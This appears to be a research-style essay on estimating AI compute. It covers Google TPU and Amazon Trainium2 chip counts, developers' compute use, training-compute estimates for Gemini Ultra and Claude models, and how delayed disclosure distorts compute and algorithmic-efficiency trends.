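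Anthropic also complicates the count because it buys Google's chips from Broadcom. Tan confirmed in December 2025 that Anthropic had placed the $10 billion order once attributed to OpenAI (SiliconANGLE, 2025). SemiAnalysis splits Anthropic's commitment of over a million TPUs into about 400,000 bought outright and 600,000 rented from Google. If the $10 billion paid for those 400,000 chips, Broadcom received about $25,000 for each, roughly twice Epoch's price of about $12,000 for a v7. The difference would come from everything else in a finished rack. An analyst who divided the $10 billion by Epoch's price would count about 830,000 chips, about twice as many as Anthropic bought, even though that price was about right for the chip alone.

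### How much of the world's compute Google owns

Epoch AI ranks Google as the world's largest owner of AI compute at the end of 2025, ahead of Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, and attributes the lead to TPUs. Google held about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 4 million of them in its own chips. The quarterly data support the TPU figure, with shipments since late 2022 totaling 3.1 million H100-equivalents by the start of November 2025 and about 3.8 million by the end of the year. Epoch AI estimates that the chip designers it covers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents in all, so Google owned about a quarter.

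The remaining million or so are mostly Nvidia chips. By August 2024 Google had ordered 400,000 Nvidia GB200s for about $15 billion, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip owners attributes about 9 percent of Nvidia's 2025 data center revenue to Google. One industry analyst claims that Google can't get enough TPUs and has to buy Nvidia's chips instead. If so, its Nvidia purchases partly reflect a shortage of TPUs and don't show that Google is losing confidence in its own chip.

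These ownership figures assign every TPU to Google and every Trainium to Amazon. That was reasonable through 2025, but it will no longer be accurate once Broadcom delivers TPUs directly to Anthropic. Still counting 400,000 TPU v7s as Google's would overstate the company's holdings by more than 900,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch plans to revise the allocation for later quarters.

Owning chips is also different from using them to develop AI. Google's chips run Search, YouTube and other services, and it rents many to cloud customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used in December 2025:

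| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

By these median estimates, DeepMind used about a third of the compute Google owned. OpenAI owns very little hardware but may have used more than DeepMind. The range for DeepMind spans a factor of 2.5 because Google doesn't disclose how it divides its chips among DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other products. A perfect count of TPUs wouldn't reduce that uncertainty.

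### Trainium2: starting from two campuses

The Broadcom method doesn't work for Amazon, which designs Trainium itself and pays its outside partners, Marvell and Alchip, comparatively little. Epoch AI therefore started with where the chips were going.

Amazon was building data centers for Anthropic under the name Project Rainier. Epoch tracked two large campuses, in New Carlisle, Indiana, and Madison, Mississippi. Satellite images show construction progress but not the number of chips, so Epoch combined them with Amazon's statements. Amazon had confirmed "nearly" 500,000 Trainium2s in New Carlisle by October 2025 and planned a million by the end of the year. Epoch estimated that in late December New Carlisle had about 714,000 and Madison about 320,000, or slightly over a million in all.

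Some Trainium2s were elsewhere, so the next step was to scale up the total. This took two assumptions:

- The two campuses held 70 to 85 percent of the Trainium2s that Anthropic used. SemiAnalysis had estimated that Anthropic's Trainium capacity in early 2025, before most of Rainier was running, was about 15 percent of what it had by the end of the year.
- Anthropic used 60 to 90 percent of all Trainium2s. Epoch calls this a rough guess. SemiAnalysis described Anthropic as the only large outside user, with needs well above Amazon's own.

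With the middle of each range, the calculation is:

(714,000 + 320,000) ÷ 0.775 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 1.78 million chips

Epoch's simulation, as currently documented, draws from the full ranges and has a median of 1.9 million, with a 90 percent range from 1.3 to 2.7 million. Epoch first published a higher figure, 2.5 million, from this kind of evidence. In the January data, Epoch commented on the Trainium2 rows that it was "relatively confident" the total exceeded 2 million.

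Amazon wrote in its fourth-quarter results, published on 5 February 2026, that "Trainium2 is fully subscribed with 1.4 million chips landed." Epoch AI replaced its own estimate with Amazon's number in March, according to its changelog.

### Where the extra 1.1 million chips came from

Epoch's first estimate, published in January, was too high by a factor of about 1.8. The documented model explains only part of that error. Its median of 1.9 million is about 1.4 times Amazon's figure, and the January estimate was about 1.3 times that median.

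The table shows how the result changes when one assumption is varied and the others stay in the middle of their ranges, except where noted.

| Assumption | Estimated Trainium2 total |
|---|---|
| All inputs at their central values | 1.78 million |
| Both shares at the low end (70% and 60%) | 2.46 million |
| Both shares at the high end (85% and 90%) | 1.35 million |
| New Carlisle at the million chips Amazon had planned | 2.27 million |
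| No Trainium2s in Madison | 1.23 million |
| Both campuses at the low end of their ranges | 1.19 million |

The two shares affect the estimate most, because the calculation divides by both of them. Low values for both are enough to raise the estimate from a million chips on the campuses to almost 2.5 million worldwide. If the campus counts and Amazon's total are both right, Rainier held 74 percent of all Trainium2s. The middle of Epoch's ranges implies 58 percent, and an estimate of 2.5 million implies 41 percent. The simplest explanation is therefore that almost all the Trainium2s Amazon built went to Anthropic, and most of those went to two sites.

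The campus counts may have been too high as well. Epoch's revised timeline estimates that Amazon received about 300,000 Trainium2s in 2024 and 450,000 in the first half of 2025. Its data center model has all 750,000 installed on the two campuses by the middle of 2025. Both can be right only if there were no Trainium2s anywhere else, which contradicts the SemiAnalysis estimate that Anthropic had some before Rainier. The model's count also fits poorly with Amazon's figure of "nearly" 500,000 in New Carlisle that October. Either the chips arrived earlier than the revised timeline estimates, or the satellite-based model counted chips before they were installed.

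Buildings and power connections can easily be ready before the chips are installed. Epoch AI lists New Carlisle at about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents, or about a million Trainium2s. Calculating from the power capacity gives nearly the same number. A Trainium2 is rated at 500 watts and a whole data center draws about twice the rating of its chips, so 1.1 gigawatts is enough for 1.1 million. That is a good estimate of how many chips the campus can hold, but the number installed on a particular day in December could have been lower.

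Some of the machines in Madison may also have used chips other than Trainium2, since Amazon has officially confirmed the chip type only for New Carlisle. But if Madison had no Trainium2s, the central estimate would fall to 1.23 million, below what Amazon disclosed, so this can't be the full explanation unless the shares were wrong in the other direction.

A better estimate was available a year earlier. In February 2025 Morgan Stanley forecast that TSMC would produce 1.1 million Trainium2s that year, based on TSMC's allocation of packaging capacity. SemiAnalysis estimated that production in 2025 was about four times that of 2024, which implies about 275,000 chips in 2024 and just under 1.4 million over the two years. The estimate's accuracy may be partly luck, since production plans could have changed after February and packaged chips take time to reach a data center. But all the chips pass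 through TSMC, so an analyst who starts there doesn't need to guess how many are outside the two campuses.

One Trainium2 is equivalent to about 0.67 of an H100, so the missing 1.1 million chips come to about 740,000 H100-equivalents, or 5 percent of the world total that Epoch had published in January. The error was modest relative to that total, but serious for comparing Amazon with Google or estimating how much hardware Anthropic could use.

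### What "landed" leaves open

Amazon's word "landed" could mean that the chips had arrived at a data center or that they were running. Epoch AI thinks "fully subscribed" suggests they were running, since customers were using all of them. If so, Amazon had received somewhat more than 1.4 million chips, because some are always waiting to be installed.

The date is also ambiguous, but the sentence appeared outside the quarterly financial tables, so it probably described 5 February rather than 31 December. If so, the year-end total was lower by the number of chips that arrived in those five weeks. On the call with investors, Amazon said "over" 1.4 million, so the number is a minimum, though Amazon would presumably have said 1.5 million if it had that many.

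Some of these effects would raise the count and others would lower it, and Epoch suggests they add perhaps 10 percent of uncertainty. That is too little to support the original estimate of 2.5 million chips. For that estimate to be right, Amazon would have had to leave 1.1 million finished chips uninstalled while telling investors that customers wanted more. SemiAnalysis estimates that each chip costs Amazon roughly $4,000, so the idle hardware would have cost about $4.4 billion.

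The 1.4 million also leaves out Amazon's other AI chips. Trainium3 became generally available in December 2025 and was in production use by February, but Epoch left it out of its February model because it had too little evidence. Morgan Stanley's old forecast was 180,000 Trainium3 chips for 2025. Estimates for Trainium1 and Inferentia, an older inference chip, range from 200,000 to a million for 2024. These chips have about 30 percent of a Trainium2's speed, so even a million of them would be less than a fifth of Amazon's in-house computing power.

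### How the Nvidia estimate compares

Nvidia provides the best test of how accurate a revenue model can be, because its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has disclosed totals excluding China for two chip generations, Hopper and Blackwell. The table shows those totals alongside the estimates for the two in-house chips.

| Chip and period | Main evidence | Company's count | Outside estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
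| Nvidia Hopper, to October 2025 | Nvidia's revenue and reported prices | 4 million | 4.3 million | 8% too high |
| Nvidia Blackwell, to October 2025 | Nvidia's revenue and reported prices | 3 million | 2.54 million | 15% too low |
| Amazon Trainium2, to the end of 2025 | Two campuses and assumed shares | 1.4 million | 2.5 million | 79% too high |
| Google TPU, January to 2 November 2025 | Broadcom's revenue and a modeled price | None | 2.35 million | Unknown |

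The two Nvidia errors partly cancel. Epoch estimates 6.84 million chips across both generations, 2 percent below Nvidia's figure of 7 million. In H100-equivalents, the estimate is about 7 percent low because the undercounted Blackwells are the faster chips. The weak point is splitting revenue between generations, as it is for TPUs, but Nvidia, unlike Google, comments on the split every quarter.

Even Huang's disclosure could mislead. His figure of 6 million Blackwell GPUs counted the two pieces of silicon inside each chip separately, so it was double the number of chips. He also said the 4 million Hoppers had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each. No comparable figures exist for the TPU, so Epoch has to model its price starting from the cost of silicon.

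Epoch AI has the most confidence in its Nvidia figures and the least in its Trainium figures. It had described the large Trainium campuses as a "robust floor" under the total, and this was correct, since it counted about a million chips on the campuses and there were 1.4 million worldwide. The error came from the chips it added to the campus count to estimate the total. The error for the TPU seems likely to fall between those for Nvidia and Trainium2. The TPU spending estimate starts from audited accounts, which are a much better basis than a guess about who uses the chips, but nobody outside Google and Broadcom can test the price and the mix of generations against a disclosed total.

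### In-house chips that the counts leave out

Besides Trainium3 and Alibaba's T-Head chips, the public data omit Meta's MTIA and Microsoft's Maia. Epoch AI reasons that most of Meta's "hundreds of thousands" of MTIA chips are the two oldest versions, each with a small fraction of an H100's speed. If Meta had 900,000 at a tenth of an H100 each, they would add 90,000 H100-equivalents, less than half a percent of the world total. The case for ignoring these chips gets weaker with each new generation. In June 2026 Broadcom reported an initial order for one gigawatt of newer MTIA chips, about the power capacity of the New Carlisle data center, with deliveries from the second half of 2027.

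The data also leave out chips from smaller merchant suppliers such as Cerebras, Groq and Intel. Intel had hoped to sell 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3 accelerators in 2025, each about equal to an H100 on paper. It then wrote off $361 million of inventory, so it probably sold far fewer.

Epoch's series for Google begins in the last quarter of 2022, so it also omits every TPU that Google installed in its first seven years of using the chip, including the v4s it had been running since 2020. A v4 counts as only 0.14 of an H100, so this hardly affects an estimate of what Google owns today. It matters more for estimating Google's compute in 2021, for which the database has no figure.

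## Estimating one training run: Gemini Ultra and Claude

Google trained Gemini 1.0 Ultra, its largest model of 2023, on TPU v4s, a chip it had announced two years earlier. Outsiders knew the chip's speed and eventually had two counts of how many chips Google might have used, but their estimates of the model's training compute still range from 5 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. They seem to have done worse with Anthropic's Claude models. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that outsiders had typically overestimated their training compute.

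### What Google disclosed about Gemini Ultra

On the day Google announced Gemini in December 2023, Google Cloud's *Enabling next-generation AI workloads* stated that Google had trained the model on TPUs and was serving it on them. The Gemini Team's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), lists the TPU v4 and v5e as the training chips, and for Ultra "a large fleet" of v4s across multiple data centers. The Google Cloud post also introduced a newer chip, the TPU v5p, as Google's most powerful accelerator yet, which could easily have led readers to assume that Gemini had been trained on it. Google gave neither the number of chips nor the training time.

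It did explain how the fleet worked. Google groups its TPU v4 chips into SuperPods of 4,096, and optical switches can rewire blocks of 64 chips within a SuperPod in about ten seconds. Data Center Dynamics' *Training Gemini* reported that the developers kept a few blocks in each SuperPod idle for breakdowns and maintenance. They needed the reserve because a larger fleet breaks down more often. So even an exact count of SuperPods would slightly overstate the number of chips working on the model.

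The only hint about how long Ultra's training took was that Google trained the smaller Gemini Pro in a matter of weeks, with a fraction of Ultra's resources. That suggests Ultra took longer, but Google could also have used more chips to finish in a similar time.

### Two chip counts and a range of answers

SemiAnalysis suggested that Google could have trained Ultra on two groups of seven SuperPods each, or 57,344 chips. The Information reported that Google had gathered 77,000 v4s for the "Gemini effort". Both figures could be right, since the effort also included smaller models, experiments and spare chips.

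A v4 has a rated speed of 275 × 10¹² FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. With the smaller count and 40 percent utilization, the hardware method gives this for a 30-day month:

57,344 chips × 275 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.4 × 2.59 million seconds = 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Here is how the total changes with the other assumptions:

| TPU v4 chips | Months | Utilization | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57,344 | 1 | 40% | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
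| 57,344 | 3 | 30% | 3.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 57,344 | 3 | 40% | 4.9 × 10²⁵ |
| 57,344 | 4 | 40% | 6.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 77,000 | 4 | 40% | 8.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 77,000 | 4 | 60% | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 77,000 | 6 | 60% | 2.0 × 10²⁶ |

Training time affects the estimate most. Increasing it from one month to six multiplies the result by six, while using the higher chip count instead of the lower one adds only about a third. The first and last rows differ by a factor of 12, or a factor of about 3.5 above or below the middle. That is only a little wider than the range Epoch AI allows for its "Confident" label, so the leaks were very informative if they were accurate.

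Epoch combined a hardware calculation of this kind with Ultra's benchmark scores. The hardware calculation gave about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, assuming 40 to 60 percent utilization, which is higher than Epoch's usual range. Epoch's notes listed a training time of three to six months, but its code used one to six. Changing the code to match the notes raised the result to 10²⁶ FLOP. Nobody outside Google could tell which range was wrong.

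The published estimate has moved by a similar amount. In February 2024, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus gave Epoch's figure as 9 × 10²⁵, and Epoch later listed 5 × 10²⁵. A SemiAnalysis chart from June 2024 put Ultra at 7 × 10²⁵. At 40 percent utilization, 14 SuperPods could reach that in a little over four months, and 77,000 chips would reach about 9 × 10²⁵ in the same time.

Differences of this size can determine whether a forecast came true. SemiAnalysis' *Google Gemini Eats the World* predicted in 2023 that Google would reach five times GPT-4's pretraining compute by the end of the year. Epoch's Speculative estimate for GPT-4 is about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which puts the predicted level at 10²⁶. The prediction was right if Ultra used 10²⁶ FLOP, but if it used 5 × 10²⁵, Google reached only half the predicted compute.

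### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

Anthropic's disclosure began as a reply to OpenAI, whose chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's pretraining loss curve in November. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, published Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, made a claim about training compute on X at almost the same time, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) attributes the same claim to Kaplan's post.

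McCandlish's claim covers most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude releases, not all of them, and counts some frontier-advancing models among that majority. In many cases, according to McCandlish, the models used considerably less than 10²⁶ FLOP. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) took this to mean that Anthropic's frontier models mostly stay below 10²⁶. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about compute scaling there, objected that "most" refers to all the models Anthropic released. A small model such as Haiku 5.5 therefore counts as much as Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic has released.

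Anthropic did not name the exceptions. Nesov thinks the Mythos and Fable models may have used more than 10²⁶, and probably Opus 5.5 as well. That would leave the earlier Opus models, from 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly 5.0, as the ones that advanced the frontier with less compute than that. This is a guess, and Opus 4.5 falls outside the claim because Anthropic released it in November 2025.

Whether the figure includes reinforcement learning matters a lot, because this second stage of training, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from scores on its attempts, can take a lot of compute. backslashN reports that McCandlish confirmed on X that the totals include it. That is consistent with *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a long account of the disclosure by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in which Kaplan refers to the total FLOP of a single training run.

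Compute is harder to count for models that share a pretraining run. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a pretraining loss of 0.279, according to 机器之心, while their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index rise from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. The simplest explanation is that Anthropic pretrained once and improved the later stages of training. Mythos Preview and Fable 5 also have the same loss, 0.250. If two models share a pretraining run, a developer could count all of its compute toward both, or count only the additional compute for the later one. Nesov suspects that Anthropic also continues pretraining old models and trains some smaller models on the output of larger ones. In the last case, the smaller model's total may not include the compute used to train the larger one.

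The loss curve can't be converted into compute, so it doesn't settle any of this. Opus 5.5 has a lower loss than Fable 5.1 (0.243 against 0.248), even though Opus models are smaller. Nesov takes this as a sign that Anthropic had found a more efficient way to pretrain.

Anthropic could benefit from a low number because it makes the company look efficient, but it used the disclosure to argue for a legal threshold that would cover more of its own models. McCandlish also acknowledged that publishing the information hurts Anthropic competitively, as IT之家 reported, and said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, though, like other outside observers, it has no access to their data.

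### How the earlier estimates compare

Kaplan and McCandlish did not list the estimates they considered too high, but some public ones clearly look it. A calculation from late 2024 started with the hardware. Anthropic had implied that it was using the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s, and Amazon was building it a Trainium2 cluster worth about 250,000. With two to four months of training in BF16 at 40 percent utilization:

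50,000 H100s: 1 × 10²⁶ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for the models of the time

250,000 H100s: 5 × 10²⁶ to 10 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for models due in mid to late 2025

The arithmetic is correct, and the hardware existed. The weak step is assuming that Anthropic would use the whole cluster for months to train one model. Anthropic's statement covers only models released in 2026, but it would be odd if Anthropic had trained its 2025 models with five to ten times as much compute as most of their successors.

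Nesov had a more specific estimate of about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the initial training of the Opus 4 models. He revised it within a day of the disclosure, and because he listed his assumptions, we can see which ones had to change. The estimate is one analyst's reasoning, and Anthropic has not confirmed any of the numbers.

His starting point was the price. A larger model costs more to run, so the price customers pay per token, together with a guess at the developer's profit margin, suggests how large the model is. His *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain* applies the same reasoning to future models. For Opus 4 it led to about 650 billion active parameters. Nesov also assumed 120 training tokens per active parameter, which he took to be about the ratio that gives the best model for a fixed amount of compute. The operation count then gives his total:

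6 × 650 billion parameters × 78 trillion tokens = 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP

To get comfortably below 10²⁶, Nesov supposed the model had taken a quarter as much compute. If the number of tokens per parameter stays the same, compute grows with the square of the model's size, so a quarter of the compute means half the parameters. But a model half the size is much cheaper to run, so at Anthropic's prices the profit margin would be too high. He could bring the margin back down by assuming Anthropic's chips reach only 0.3 of their rated performance when serving users, instead of the 0.6 to 0.7 he had used before.

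Nesov thought it more likely that several of his assumptions had each been somewhat off:

| Assumption for the Opus 4 models | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Number format in training | FP8 | BF16 |
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Utilization when serving users | 0.6–0.7 | About 0.4 |
| Training hardware | 50,000 H100s | 25,000 H100s |
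| Training compute, by operation count | 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The revised numbers are consistent with each other. At 40 percent training utilization, 50,000 H100s running in FP8 would take 88 days to reach the earlier total, and 25,000 running in BF16 would take 85 days to reach the new one. Reinforcement learning could also add 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to the new total before the model passes 10²⁶ FLOP.

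The revised figures could still be wrong, because a single upper limit can't determine this many unknowns. Other combinations fit just as well. For example, Nesov could have kept the 650 billion parameters and cut the tokens to 30 per parameter, for a total of 7.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the Opus 4 models are among those that used "considerably less", even the revised total is too high.

Nesov also applied the correction to models that don't exist yet. He had expected Anthropic's next large pretraining run, which the company has delayed to January 2027, to take 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in FP8, but now expects about 1.5 × 10²⁷ in BF16. He considers 3 × 10²⁶ possible for Fable 5, which would make it one of the exceptions.

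### Why the number format matters

The number format affects the hardware method but not the operation count. An H100 does 1,979 × 10¹² operations per second in FP8 and half that in BF16. If an outsider knew that a developer had run 50,000 H100s for 88 days at 40 percent utilization, but not which format it used, the estimate would be 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP for FP8 or 1.5 × 10²⁶ for BF16. The gap may be a bit smaller, since a run in FP8 may achieve a lower share of the chip's rated speed.

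Anthropic gave its limit in FLOP without specifying a number format. Anyone estimating the number of chips or the training time from that limit therefore has to guess the format, as Nesov did.

New chips are making the problem worse. Nesov estimates that Nvidia's Rubin is 4.4 times as fast in FP8 as in BF16, whereas the usual ratio is two. An outsider who knew exactly how many Rubins a developer used, for how long and at what utilization, would still be off by more than a factor of four if they assumed the wrong format.

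Converting chips to H100-equivalents can cause a similar error. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* uses 8-bit speed for the conversion, so 77,000 TPU v4s count as about 10,700 H100s. But the H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, while the v4 is no faster, so in a 16-bit training run those TPUs match about 21,400 H100s. Multiplying 10,700 by the H100's 16-bit (BF16) speed would therefore give half the right figure for Gemini Ultra. The conversion works well in either format for chips that also double their speed in 8-bit, such as the TPU v6e.

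For some older models, the relevant operations were on whole numbers, and Epoch AI's database records those counts in the same field as FLOP.

### The compute that no model's total includes

Anthropic could reach 10²⁶ FLOP very quickly if it used everything it had. Epoch estimates that the company was using 1.19 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. In BF16 at 40 percent utilization:

1.19 million × 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.4 = 4.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s

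10²⁶ FLOP ÷ 4.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s ≈ 212,000 seconds, or about two and a half days

Epoch's 90 percent range for the number of chips gives 1.7 to 3.5 days. No one could run such a job in practice, because the chips are of several types and spread across many places. But the calculation shows that a released model may account for only a small share of its developer's compute. Over a year, the same chips could do about 150 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so ten models at 10²⁶ FLOP each would use less than 7 percent of that.

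Much of the rest goes to experiments. Developers test training methods on a small scale before committing to an expensive run, and Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer for *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that the big companies are putting a lot of their total compute into this. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said on a podcast that you want to be sure the algorithm is right before you use it for the large run. Transformer's article gives Grok 4 as a possible example of what happens otherwise. xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, but it wasn't markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and some suspect that it lacked the other companies' algorithmic improvements.

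Economists of AI research treat this compute as a separate input. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to (research labor)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45. In this model, doubling the compute for experiments while labor stays the same would speed up progress by 37 percent, even if the training compute of the next released model didn't change. According to 机器之心, Kaplan said that a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP, but would still need huge amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

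Failed runs are harder to classify. If engineers abandon a run halfway, its compute belongs to no released model. If a hardware fault makes them go back to a saved copy and repeat a day's work, the operation count excludes the lost day because it didn't contribute to the final model. An estimate from chips and calendar time includes that day unless the analyst lowers the assumed utilization. The two estimates could differ noticeably for a fleet as large as Gemini Ultra's, where faults are frequent.

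Serving users takes another share of compute, and it has become harder to distinguish from training. In reinforcement learning, the model largely generates attempts, which is the same work as answering a user. AlphaZero's practice games raised the same problem in 2017. Anyone comparing two developers' totals would need to know whether each counts the attempts or only the updates to the model.

Outsiders have little evidence of how a company divides its compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts DeepMind's share of Google's compute at slightly under half, while Epoch's separate estimates of users and owners imply about a third. Ownership records don't reveal how much compute OpenAI and Anthropic use, because Epoch finds that their cloud partners own virtually all of the hardware. Developers have to supply the figures themselves. Anthropic has started to do so in *Measurements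 for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which treats compute allocation as a separate measurement, and it plans to give independent evaluators access to the underlying data.

### How often developers name their hardware

Google at least named the chip it used for Ultra. To find out how often developers do this, Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, examined the 4,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, as of early May 2026. They searched each model's description page, code repository and any linked paper for signs of the training chip. Strong evidence, such as a mention of Nvidia's CUDA software, could be enough on its own. When the evidence was weaker, they used a language model to judge it.

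For more than 40 percent of the 3,876 models, they found no public sign of the chips used. Most of the rest, 1,581 models, showed signs of Nvidia chips. Among the notable laboratories, only Zhipu AI had documented training on Huawei's Ascend chips. News reports have widely linked DeepSeek to Ascend, but the company has not confirmed this in its model descriptions or technical reports.

The audit could overstate how common disclosure is, because CUDA instructions on a model's page may only explain how to run the model. It could also understate it, since Ríos and colleagues note that some information appears only in Chinese-language announcements, which their search would have missed.

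They also looked only for the type of chip. A model passes if its developer mentions an H100, even without saying how many were used or for how long, so the share of models whose training compute an outsider could calculate from the hardware must be well below 60 percent. This is less of a problem for open models, because anyone can download the model and count its parameters, which leaves only the number of training tokens unknown.

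Outsiders can't count a closed model's parameters, and they know less about its hardware than about an open model's. Epoch's database lists training hardware for only 38 percent of the notable closed models, and some of those entries come from sources other than the developer. According to public reports, Anthropic and OpenAI have both used chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, but neither discloses which chips trained which model or how it split the work among them.

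## What late disclosure does to compute trends and forecasts

Frontier training compute grows so fast that information a few months old can greatly understate the current frontier. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) assumed that the compute used in the largest training run would keep growing 4.6-fold a year. The examples below round that to 4.5.

### How a lag changes the visible trend

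Suppose frontier compute grows by a factor g each year and the newest facts outsiders have are L years old. They then see the frontier as it was L years ago:

visible frontier = true frontier ÷ g^L

At 4.5-fold annual growth, outsiders underestimate frontier compute by a factor of 4.5 if disclosure lags by a year and by a factor of 2.1 if it lags by six months. If the lag stays constant, the factor is the same every year, so outsiders still estimate the growth rate correctly.

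If the lag changes, they get the growth rate wrong too. Writing dL/dt for the change in the lag per year:

apparent log growth = log g × (1 − dL/dt)

Suppose developers at first disclose their compute a year late, then steadily reduce the delay to zero over the next two years. The lag shrinks by half a year per year, so dL/dt is −0.5 and the apparent growth factor is 4.5^1.5, or about 9.5.

| Year | True frontier | Lag | Visible frontier |
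|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 year | 0.22 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 6 months | 2.1 |
| 2 | 20.3 | None | 20.3 |

Once the lag reaches zero, apparent growth drops from 9.5-fold back to 4.5-fold, and an outsider could easily mistake this for a slowdown in AI. A lag that grows from zero to one year over two years makes 4.5-fold growth look like 2.1-fold. If developers stop disclosing altogether, the lag grows by a year every year and the visible frontier stops growing.

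Google's TPUs are a real example of a shrinking lag. Google had the v4 running at least ten months before announcing it in May 2021, but announced Ironwood in April 2025, some months before production began. The lag fell by roughly 1.3 years in 3.9 years. If TPU speed had grown 1.6-fold a year, Epoch's figure for AI chips in general, a chart by announcement date would show growth of almost 1.9-fold a year. Over those 3.9 years, the chart would show an improvement of about 11-fold, when the real one would have been about 6-fold.

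Analysts can avoid most of this distortion by plotting each chip or model at the date of its first use or release and adding details as they become known. This corrects the older part of the chart, but the most recent part, which forecasters rely on heavily, still lacks whatever developers haven't yet disclosed.

### Algorithmic efficiency as a remainder

Outsiders can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly. They usually estimate how much compute a reference model would have needed to reach a new model's benchmark scores, which researchers call effective compute, and then divide by the compute they think the new model used:

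algorithmic efficiency = effective compute ÷ training compute

Any error in estimated training compute therefore causes an opposite error in estimated efficiency. If an analyst overestimates a model's compute threefold, the efficiency estimate will be a third of the true value.

Errors in compute estimates distort measured efficiency growth only if they change over time. Suppose efficiency rises sixfold in a year, the rate Ho and colleagues estimated. An analyst who overestimates compute threefold at both the start and the end of the year still measures sixfold growth. If the first estimate is right, the analyst measures twofold growth when the second is three times too high and 18-fold growth when it is three times too low.

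Late disclosure and bad guesses about compute can skew estimates of efficiency in different directions. An analyst who compares this year's benchmark scores with last year's compute will overestimate efficiency. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that outsiders had overestimated the compute behind Claude, which means they will have underestimated its efficiency.

Such errors also affect how much of AI progress people attribute to better algorithms. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency sixfold, effective compute grows 27-fold, and efficiency accounts for 54 percent of that growth on a logarithmic scale. If compute had grown only 2.5-fold, efficiency would have had to grow 10.8-fold to produce the same total, and would account for 72 percent. *My picture of the present in AI*, a 2026 forum post, guesses that algorithmic progress makes up perhaps 60 or 80 percent of overall AI progress.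 Without better compute figures, it is hard to tell whether that is more accurate than a guess of 50 percent.

The choice of models can also bias the result. Analysts can use only models whose compute they know or can estimate, and developers don't decide at random what to disclose. If the most efficient companies are also the most secretive, analysts who rely on well-documented models will underestimate efficiency at the frontier.

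Researchers can avoid these problems by training the models themselves. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han (2026) took a public training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained a model on each combination with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the period, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better models had made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains multiply to about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

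That is far below sixfold a year, which compounds to about 47,000-fold over six years. Errors in outside compute estimates can't explain the gap, because they would have had to change by a factor of about 1,000 over the period. The gap is more likely due to Patel and Han testing only public methods, at a very small scale, and leaving out reinforcement learning. Their compute figures are exact, but they may not apply to the models that forecasters care about.

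### AlphaGo Zero and the 3.4-month doubling time

OpenAI's "AI and Compute" (2018) found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase from the image-recognition network AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero.

OpenAI counted operations where the papers gave enough detail and otherwise used the hardware method, usually assuming 33 percent utilization. It confirmed most of its figures with the papers' authors and aimed to be within a factor of two to three. For AlexNet the two methods agreed well, at 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. (One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s kept up for a day, or 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.)

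AlphaGo Zero is the highest point on OpenAI's trend, but the worked examples in the appendix do not include it. Multiplying the AlexNet figure by 300,000 gives about 1,700 petaflop/s-days, or 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, for AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind had not published how many TPUs played the practice games, so outsiders had to infer the number unless DeepMind helped them.

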